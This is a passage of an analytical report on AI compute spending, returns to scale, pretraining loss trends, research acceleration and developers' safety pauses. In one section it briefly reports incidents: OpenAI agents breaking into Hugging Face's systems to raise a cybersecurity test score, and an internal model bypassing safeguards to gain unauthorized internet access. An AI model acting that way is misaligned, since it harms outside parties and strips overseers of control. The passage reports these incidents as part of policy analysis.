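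Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up. There is good evidence that ideas spread fast. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several other developers had reasoning models within months of OpenAI introducing o1. One of these models, R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A speculative estimate for o1 is ten times as much.

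Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that such developers can fully make up for having a tenth of the compute, because a technique narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller developer more than the leader. Leaders can copy too, especially from rivals that publish their models. They also have more compute for the experiments that produce new methods, and they pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even if a smaller developer understood a new method on the day of its release, it would still need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leaders would advance further in that time.

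Training on a stronger model's outputs, usually called distillation, helps laggards the most. It requires little data, since distilling R1 took around 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But small models lose much of the stronger model's ability. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent. Leaders can also choose not to release their best models.

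Epoch AI roughly guesses, from patchy evidence, that distillation reduces the compute a laggard needs several-fold, but not tenfold. In a contest with r at 1, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute wins 9 percent of the time. If distillation made its compute go four times as far, it would win 29 percent of the time. That would greatly help the laggard, but the leader would still have a strong reason to buy compute. Whether a lead in compute lasts as a lead in capability is a separate question.

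Some of the laggards may not be competing to build the most capable models. Epoch AI suggests that Chinese developers could aim for cheaper ones instead, and there is a market for them. Moonshot AI, which publishes the weights of its models, told Shontell that 70 percent of its usage comes from outside China.

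## How much a doubling of compute really buys

The four explanations disagree about why developers keep doubling their compute, but all of them assume that each doubling adds about the same amount of capability. Epoch AI's trends allow a rough check. Fivefold growth a year is 2.32 doublings. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, so if compute gets all the credit, a doubling buys

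14 / 2.32 ≈ 6.0 points

Models without reasoning gained only 6 points a year, or 2.6 points per doubling of compute. Epoch AI's fivefold annual growth rate covers models with and without reasoning, so compute alone should have raised both groups' scores at the same rate. Either each doubling began to raise scores by much more in late 2024, or something else was raising them.

### Sharing the credit

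The change in pace was probably real. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early results on four measures and checked how well each predicted later models' results. On three of the measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

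Within the same few months, developers gave models more inference compute, and the models began to write out their reasoning. Developers also made heavier use of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to favor the attempts that succeed. Epoch AI can't tell how much each change contributed to the acceleration. Its three accelerating measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. The fourth measure, WeirdML, gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress on WeirdML stayed linear, although Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results to compare.

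Methods had also been improving before reasoning models. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, estimates from more than 200 evaluations that the compute needed for a given result halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 90 percent interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. Halving every 8 months is equivalent to a 2.8-fold increase in compute each year, and the ends of the interval are equivalent to 64-fold and 1.5-fold increases. The table shows the yearly rise in the index divided by the combined total of these gains and the fivefold growth in compute.

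| Yearly gain from better methods | Total doublings a year | Points per doubling, reasoning models | Points per doubling, other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| 1.5-fold | 2.9 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| 2.8-fold | 3.8 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| 64-fold | 8.3 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

On the central estimate, doubling compute adds 3.7 points rather than 6.0. But a constant rate of improvement in methods can't explain why reasoning models progress faster. For progress to rise from 6 points a year to 14 while each doubling still added 1.6 points, methods would have had to improve nearly a hundredfold a year. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning may have provided that much improvement on the tasks in the index, but they also use compute, so some of their contribution is due to compute.

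The sources of progress may be hard to separate cleanly. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired each year's public methods with each year's public training text from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on every combination. Better text cut the compute needed for a given result 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, which is noticeably less than the central estimate of Ho and colleagues. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a fifty-millionth of what xAI used for Grok 4, and Patel and Han suspect that selecting text carefully matters less for big models.

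They also argue that better designs mattered mainly because they made large amounts of compute usable. As training runs grow, memory runs out and the adjustments to the model's parameters can grow out of control or shrink to nothing. If a developer in 2019 had obtained today's chips, much of that compute would probably have been useless. The yearly doublings of compute and the improvements in methods therefore depend on each other, so one can't find the value of the doublings by subtracting the effect of the improvements.

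### OpenAI's loss curve

Pretraining loss avoids one complication, the effect of reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports OpenAI's internal losses for 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist and considers progress in pretraining the key to understanding advances in AI.

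GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 later produced OpenAI's major results in mathematics. These losses are far below the 1.69 floor in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, but that floor applies to the text they trained on, and code is easier to predict.

Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, plotted the losses against release dates. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a ratio between four and ten.

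Steady growth in compute shouldn't produce such a bend. On the curve that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, fivefold annual growth removes about 22 percent of the remaining distance to the floor each year, so the yearly falls get smaller. If the slow years had been steady fivefold growth on that curve, a yearly fall of 0.022 would put OpenAI's models only about 0.1 above the floor, and the floor for this code near 0.8. But the loss has since reached 0.76. Unless code follows a very different curve from web text, OpenAI's models still had room to improve between 2023 and 2025, and something must have held back the compute or the methods used in pretraining.

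In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues for a mundane explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI had far more chips than its last successful pretraining run had needed. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra left enough time to train on those chips. gw isn't certain of this explanation but considers it the leading one.

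This explanation fits the numbers quite well. A developer that missed two years of fivefold growth could use 25 times as much compute in its next run, which would remove 39 percent of the distance to the loss floor on the curve for web text. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, or a little under 0.06 a year. If a developer's loss had fallen at that average rate every year, its trend would have no bend.

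GPT-4.5 is further evidence for this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older, while the larger GPT-4.5 had about the same loss as the later GPT-5.5. OpenAI could evidently reach a lower loss in early 2025 by training a bigger model, but it then discontinued that model and for a while made progress through reinforcement learning and reasoning instead.

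Some of the flat stretch could also come from the measurement. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and a larger vocabulary usually means fewer and longer tokens. If tokens get 5 percent longer, the loss per token rises from 0.91 to 0.96 even if the model predicts the code equally well. It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this. The sample of code is also small, and Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it. A change of tokens in 2024 could hide earlier progress, but it wouldn't explain why loss fell so fast in 2026.

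### When loss and capability part ways

The models' capability scores show no matching bend in 2026. They rose quickly while loss was nearly flat, and continued at about the same pace when loss began to fall. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released 11 months later. Their pretraining losses were roughly the same, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, a 22-point gain that takes more than a year and a half on the frontier trend.

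Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarizes a possible reason offered by METR. A model's score depends partly on its loss and partly on how well it uses additional output tokens, for instance to reason at length. The balance between the two has varied across OpenAI's models over time. Better use of tokens could have raised scores before 2026 with little help from pretraining. METR describes this as a hypothesis in an unfinished note. It also requires a coincidence, because gains from longer reasoning would have had to slow at about the time pretraining sped up. Otherwise, scores would have risen faster than before.

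In December, Anthropic published its own loss curve. Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is excellent for research and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan adds that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised scores on the Epoch index while barely changing the loss.

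By METR's reading, which Techkoll also reports, Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. That makes gw's explanation, a stall particular to OpenAI, more likely. But Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, and a stall at OpenAI can't explain that. The two companies used different text, so the sizes of the falls aren't comparable.

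Both curves plot loss against time, not compute, so they don't show how many points, or how large a fall in loss, a doubling of compute produces. They do rule out the idea that pretraining had reached its limit. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed OpenAI's data because closed developers had published so little evidence on this question.

### What sped up Anthropic

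Between August and October 2026, a small team from METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team reviewed internal scores, training compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and tentatively concludes that other factors were more important in late 2025.

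This finding concerns the change in pace, so compute could still account for much of the progress Anthropic was making all along. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. If the pace of overall progress doubles while training compute grows at the same rate as before, better methods have to supply all the extra growth. Cotra estimates they would need to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

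The requirement is even larger under Epoch AI's central figures. Fivefold growth in compute and threefold growth from methods add up to 3.9 doublings a year. To double that rate to 7.8 while compute still supplies 2.3, methods would have to supply 5.5, which is equivalent to a 45-fold increase in compute every year instead of a threefold one. Compute would then account for 30 percent of progress, down from 59 percent.

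But researchers need compute to find better methods, because they have to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter equally, in a simple formula in which research output is proportional to

√(labor × experiment compute)

If compute for experiments stays fixed, researchers must in effect work four to nine times as fast to produce two to three times as much. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times, because the easiest improvements are made first. By the same formula, quadrupling experiment compute doubles research output. Some of the progress that the accounting credits to methods is therefore due to compute, which also takes up most of Anthropic's research budget.

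The evidence for the doubling is hard to assess from outside. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the benchmark analysis, and it falls to 1.4-fold when the data include other developers' models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at the public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no change in the rate of progress. That reading is much harder to defend when the unreleased models are included.

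Compute may still have caused part of the jump, since Mythos is a larger class of model than Opus, the previous leader. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, and found that this fit the data quite well. On this reading, Anthropic got a one-off gain from a larger model and a smaller acceleration from everything else.

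Another objection concerns timing. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If reinforcement learning explains OpenAI's speedup, it could also explain Anthropic's a year later. METR's view rests partly on evidence that outsiders can't see, so this objection remains serious. If it is right, it changes the account of who or what improved the methods, but faster compute growth is still not part of the explanation.

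### The same lead on different scales

Whether returns look constant, shrinking or growing depends on the choice of scale, which even perfect data on compute would not settle. Comparing a rich developer with a poor one shows this most clearly.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares two developers that each start with a training budget of $1,000. The leader raises its budget 3.57-fold a year, while the "meek" developer never raises its budget. Each year, both benefit from chips that do 1.4 times as much computing per dollar and methods that improve 2.8-fold. Loss follows almost the same curve that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, but with effective compute in place of training compute. The table gives the leader's advantage in loss and in doublings of compute, the relevant measure if capability is logarithmic.

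| Years since the start | Leader's budget as a multiple of the other's | Leader's advantage in loss | Leader's advantage in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.12 | 1.8 |
| 3.3 | 70 | 0.20 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.09 | 18 |
| 20 | 110 billion | 0.01 | 37 |

The advantage in loss peaks after 3.3 years and then fades, because the leader is near the floor while the other developer is still approaching it. Under the 2020 scaling laws, which give a much flatter curve, the advantage peaks after about ten years. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with exponentially larger budgets will eventually have little advantage in capability. On the logarithmic scale, however, the advantage grows by the same amount every year.

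A small difference in loss can also be easy to notice. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how many tokens of text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts the text better, with a 5 percent chance of error. By their formula, the observer needs about 13 tokens when the advantage is at its peak and about 220, still less than a page, after twenty years.

Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence from real models. Models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens have come much closer to the best ones on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning, but with model size as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or even growing. They also limit their argument to models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, and are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning, where a model can learn skills that aren't in the text.

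*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, explains why the scale matters so much. It proves that on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers, the poor developer eventually catches up with the rich one. For well-behaved measures without a limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, which is an extremely slow rate. A score proportional to log C grows faster than that, so the gap persists under logarithmic returns.

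They give the example of two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible. The other wants to hand over the longest task that the agent can finish with a tolerable error rate. The first engineer will eventually see hardly any difference between an expensive model and a cheap one, because neither model can succeed more than 100 percent of the time, but the second will continue to see a difference.

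Both kinds of measure can come from the same model. Suppose a task takes T tokens, the model has to get each one right, and its loss above the floor is L per token. If errors are independent, its chance of success is

success = e^(−L × T)

The model succeeds half the time on tasks of length T = 0.69 / L, where L is the loss. Each row in the table halves the loss, which takes about 90 times as much compute under the usual scaling law.

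| Loss above the floor | Success on a 100-token task | Gain in percentage points | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | – | 69 tokens |
| 0.005 | 61% | 24 | 139 tokens |
| 0.0025 | 78% | 17 | 277 tokens |
| 0.00125 | 88% | 10 | 555 tokens |
| 0.000625 | 94% | 6 | 1,109 tokens |

With each doubling of compute, success on the fixed task improves by less, while the length of task a model can manage doubles. The example's assumption that errors are independent is too simple, because a model that notices a mistake can often fix it. But the example shows that the same models, at the same cost, can have sharply diminishing returns on one measure and returns that don't diminish per doubling of compute on another.

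The Epoch index is closer to the measures without an upper limit. Indexes of this kind are built on the assumption that each additional point of capability multiplies a model's odds of solving a given question by a constant. So if the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, the odds of success rise as a power of compute. Fogelson and colleagues cite earlier work that found this linear relationship. They consider it plausible that underlying capability is logarithmic in compute, and that individual benchmarks flatten only because scores cannot exceed 100 percent.

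### What compute's share would change

An experiment could separate the effects of compute and methods better than any of these trends. A developer would train models at several amounts of compute with one fixed recipe and then with a newer one, keeping reinforcement learning and inference compute constant. If the newer recipe gives a higher line with the same slope, better methods add the same gain at every level of compute. If it gives a steeper line, they increase the gain from each doubling. Patel and Han have done something similar at small scale, and frontier developers probably have much of the data already. OpenAI could help considerably by publishing the training compute of its 13 models next to their losses.

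If better methods account for a large share of progress, that weakens the view that logarithmic returns lead developers to want ever more compute. With methods improving at the usual threefold a year, a developer that froze its compute budget would keep a little over half of its pace. If methods now improve 45-fold a year, it would keep 78 percent, at least until its researchers were slowed by a lack of compute for experiments. A developer that wanted only steady progress could get most of it without exponential spending.

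For a developer that follows the restraint argument, compute's share of the gains determines how large the budget should be. If a doubling adds 3.7 points instead of 6.0, and each point is worth the same amount of money, the best budget is 39 percent smaller, but it still stays constant over time. Even if compute caused the entire rise from 2.6 to 6.0 points per doubling, that would justify a one-time 2.3-fold increase in the budget, while training costs at their present growth rate rise 43-fold in three years.

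The commercial explanation is not very sensitive to how progress is split between compute and methods. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than quadrupled in 2025. Suppose the value of their output grew fourfold because their models improved. If methods get no credit, the value elasticity of compute is 0.86, and the best amount of compute to buy grows about 18-fold a year as chips get cheaper. If methods improve 2.8-fold a year, the elasticity falls to 0.52, but better methods also make compute more worthwhile, so the best amount still grows about sevenfold. If methods improve 64-fold a year, the elasticity is only 0.24, and the best amount grows about sixfold. All three rates are above the actual fivefold growth in compute.

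The share of revenue growth that comes from better models matters far more. If half of the growth came from people adopting existing models, so that better models only doubled the value of the output each year, the best purchase would grow 2.0- to 2.8-fold. Commercial value alone would then fall well short of explaining the spending, however the credit were divided between compute and methods.

In the contest model, spending is proportional to r, the exponent that converts relative compute into odds of winning. If a doubling of compute adds 39 percent fewer points and customers respond to points as before, r and spending both fall by 39 percent. They would fall much further if most customers resembled the engineer with fixed tasks, because a lead would stop mattering once every model did those tasks well.

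A better method works like additional compute, but it gives a developer an advantage over rivals only until they copy it. If one developer improved its methods 45-fold in a year and a rival managed threefold, the rival would need 15 times as much compute to stay level. Few developers could buy that much in a year, so the rival would have more reason to spend on catching up in research, including on compute for experiments.

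## What developers do when they could hold back

A developer that finds a better method can spend as much as before and get a better model, or spend less and get a model as good as its last one. Developers face similar choices when revenue is lower than expected or when rivals offer to slow down. The four explanations of their spending predict different decisions in these cases.

### Four sets of predictions

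If appetite drives the spending, a developer would keep multiplying its compute even without rivals or revenue, as long as someone supplied the chips and money. If commercial value drives it, spending should follow the revenue the developer expects. If rivalry drives it, spending should fall once developers make a credible joint commitment to restraint. A developer that follows the restraint argument keeps its budget flat whatever its rivals do.

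The table applies the simplest version of each model to three events. For commercial value, it uses an elasticity of 0.45, the figure at which cheaper chips and better methods together justify fivefold growth.

| Explanation | AI turns out to be worth half as much | Rivals disappear | Better methods make compute three times as effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appetite | Keeps multiplying until the money runs out | Keeps multiplying | Keeps multiplying |
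| Commercial value | Spending falls by 72% | No change | Spending rises 2.5-fold |
| Rivalry | Spending falls by half | Spending falls to almost nothing | No change |
| Restraint | Spending falls by half, then stays flat | No change | No change |

Under rivalry, one developer's restraint has little effect on the others. In the model contest for a $400 billion prize, a developer whose rival halves its budget should cut its own only from $100 billion to $91 billion. A developer that spends 10 percent less than the optimal amount in that model gives up only half a percent of its expected gain, so it can make a modest sacrifice for safety even under intense rivalry.

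### GPT-5's smaller training run

Each of OpenAI's earlier GPT generations had used far more training compute than the last, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to advances in post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Developers had typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. With the techniques behind reasoning models, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, developers could now match a model that once took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training.

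OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But post-training takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and it needs good training data that OpenAI may not have had. OpenAI was also in a hurry, because Anthropic's models were better at coding and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. If Epoch AI is right, competition made this training run smaller, because a larger one would have finished too late.

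Epoch AI estimates that, despite the saving, OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably cost more in total than developing GPT-4.5. The 80 percent increase fits the other three explanations but not a flat budget, which better methods should have left unchanged. OpenAI's annualized revenue more than tripled over the same period, so it had plenty of new money to spend.

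Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at a hundredth of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, and after that each increase would add substantially to the cost of the whole run. Epoch AI therefore forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless OpenAI ran short of text or of tasks for reinforcement learning. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-6's training compute, though a return to larger runs would explain the rapid fall in its pretraining loss in 2026.

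GPT-5 was also less of an exception than it seemed. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. At fivefold annual growth, compute would have increased 56-fold over that time. The fivefold trend describes the largest training runs, and some of those, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't produce clearly better models. So the developers with the best models held back on training runs for quite a while, but kept buying chips throughout.

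### Delays for safety

OpenAI interrupted its training at least twice in 2026. In July its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

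A company may stop after an accident whatever its reasons for spending. Anthropic's delay is a better test, because Amodei says that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted it. On November 30, 2026, he announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights (the parameters a thief would need to run a copy) and its alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to projects such as alignment. Anthropic had ample money at the time. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that its stock market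 listing had raised $81 billion eleven days before the announcement.

Diminishing returns are not among these reasons, so the delay, though an act of restraint, is not evidence for the restraint argument.

Amodei's willingness to go further depends heavily on other developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes his view that six weeks is very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

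*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access much like that of employees, a step the company would take on its own. Limiting the rate of progress would require cooperation from the other developers in democratic countries and, for some kinds of coordination, government support. A third step would bring in authoritarian governments. Anthropic's conditions for a global slowdown or pause were that the leading developers take part and be able to show credibly that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

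The six-week delay probably sets Anthropic back by much less than six weeks. Its other research continues in the meantime. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled how the delay affects when dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median of two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

Lifland expects more from another of Amodei's measures, an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model in research on more capable ones. He estimates that keeping this up throughout a period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day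 wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, wonders whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, counts the transfer of researchers to safety work as a real sacrifice. Investors don't seem to have been alarmed. Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement.

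### Compute purchases during the delays

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic announced cuts to compute purchases alongside these delays, and Anthropic's compute costs rose steeply in the third quarter of 2026. By early September Anthropic had made some temporary changes to its pace, which Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, described to Fortune (2026) as a good first step. Yet Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of its third-quarter compute on expensive short-term contracts, which were presumably the easiest purchases to do without.

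These purchases don't prove that the slowdown was insincere, or that Anthropic wants compute for its own sake. Anthropic can't cancel most of its long-term contracts, and developers order data centres a year or two ahead, so a six-week delay would barely affect what they buy. A developer that postpones a training run can also use the chips to serve more customers, run safety experiments or do more post-training.

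Dean and Larsen (2026) base their proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* on this flexibility. In their example, a developer reduces the share of its compute that goes to research on more capable models from 66 to 20 percent, and uses 51 percent to serve customers. It doesn't have to buy fewer chips. But if its total compute kept growing fourfold a year, after about ten months the 20 percent share would provide as much research compute as the developer had before the cut. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company divides its compute, and Anthropic would expect that division to shift if developers coordinated on pacing.

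xAI did give up some compute in 2026, but for money. It agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. By Epoch AI's estimates, Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, out of the 600,000 to 700,000 that xAI was using at the end of 2025. Anthropic had at least a million. If only these two were competing and odds followed compute one for one, the transfer of Colossus 1 would reduce xAI's chance of winning from about 39 to 21 percent.

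A developer that cared only about its own compute, or only about beating Anthropic, would need a good reason to rent chips to Anthropic. Commercial value is one, because Anthropic had more customers waiting and may have paid well above the usual price. But xAI also planned to expand Colossus 2 to the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s. It may have rented out chips to afford more later, and a developer that wanted unlimited compute might do the same.

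### Offers to slow down together

In 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that each company is under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate, industry-wide slowdown. Axios compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by racing, although all would be better off if none did.

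The executives' response to Amodei's September essay gave that view some support. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells many of the chips, had dissented two days earlier.

Public agreement commits a developer to little, and more specific proposals followed only in November. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss curve, even though it gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. He expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, not far below the 0.76 that OpenAI had already reached. He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until people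 had become better at understanding and monitoring AI in some specific way, such as by finding a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. According to Mowshowitz, Altman wrote that he hoped the field could agree on such limits.

Kaplan answered for Anthropic on December 4 by publishing its loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. He also described drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. Reinforcement learning barely changes loss, so a developer could keep its loss above the agreed limit and still make its models much more capable.

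Rivals also can't compare their models' losses directly. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose OpenAI's model has a loss of 0.76 per token on a passage of 100 tokens. If Anthropic splits the same passage into 130 tokens, an equally good model would have a loss of 0.58 per token, and would seem to have crossed a limit that OpenAI's hadn't reached. Developers could fix this by measuring loss per character on the same text, but each would have to trust that the others hadn't trained on that text.

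All of these proposals would limit capabilities or the speed of research, and none would cap what developers spend on chips. That is odd if rivalry explains the spending, because in the contest model both developers gain when both halve their budgets. One possible reason is antitrust law. On September 18, 2026, six days after the executives' show of agreement, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press story *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), they alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

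An open agreement to buy fewer chips would be even easier to challenge in court than public support for a slowdown, so the lack of one is weak evidence of whether developers would like such an agreement. The suit also doesn't establish that they had any agreement.

There are other reasons to be careful with what executives say about rivalry. A company sounds better blaming its pace on competitors than admitting it wants the profits, and common limits could protect today's leaders from developers who are catching up. But fear of losing a race can evidently also influence people who have no stake in the revenue. Lifland, who sells no AI models, would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing to China.

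### The limit on chip supply

Developers may soon have to expand their computing power more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The world's stock of AI compute only tripled in 2025, and the computing power of newly sold AI chips is now growing about 2.5-fold a year.

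OpenAI's compute could grow faster than the world's only if OpenAI took a larger share of the total. At the end of 2025 it had 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute, and together with Anthropic it had 15 to 20 percent. If the two companies start at 20 percent and their compute keeps growing fourfold a year while the world's triples, they will have about 80 percent within five years. If the world's compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, they will have all of it in less than three and a half years.

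After that, their compute can't grow faster than the total supply, so slower growth doesn't necessarily mean that developers want less compute or have noticed their diminishing returns. A developer that wants four times as much compute but can get only 2.5 times as much will grow at the same rate as one that wants only 2.5 times as much.

Prices can show whether developers want more computing than chipmakers can supply. If they do, they bid against each other and the price rises. If they want less, prices fall, chips sit idle and developers try to get out of contracts. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the hourly price of AI chips had risen about 30 percent that year, and named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely causes of the tight supply. A developer with a flat budget would have bought about 23 percent less compute at the higher price, but OpenAI was on course for another year of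 roughly fourfold growth.

High prices can't show why developers want the chips, because appetite, expected revenue and fear of rivals would all push up the bidding.

### What would separate the explanations

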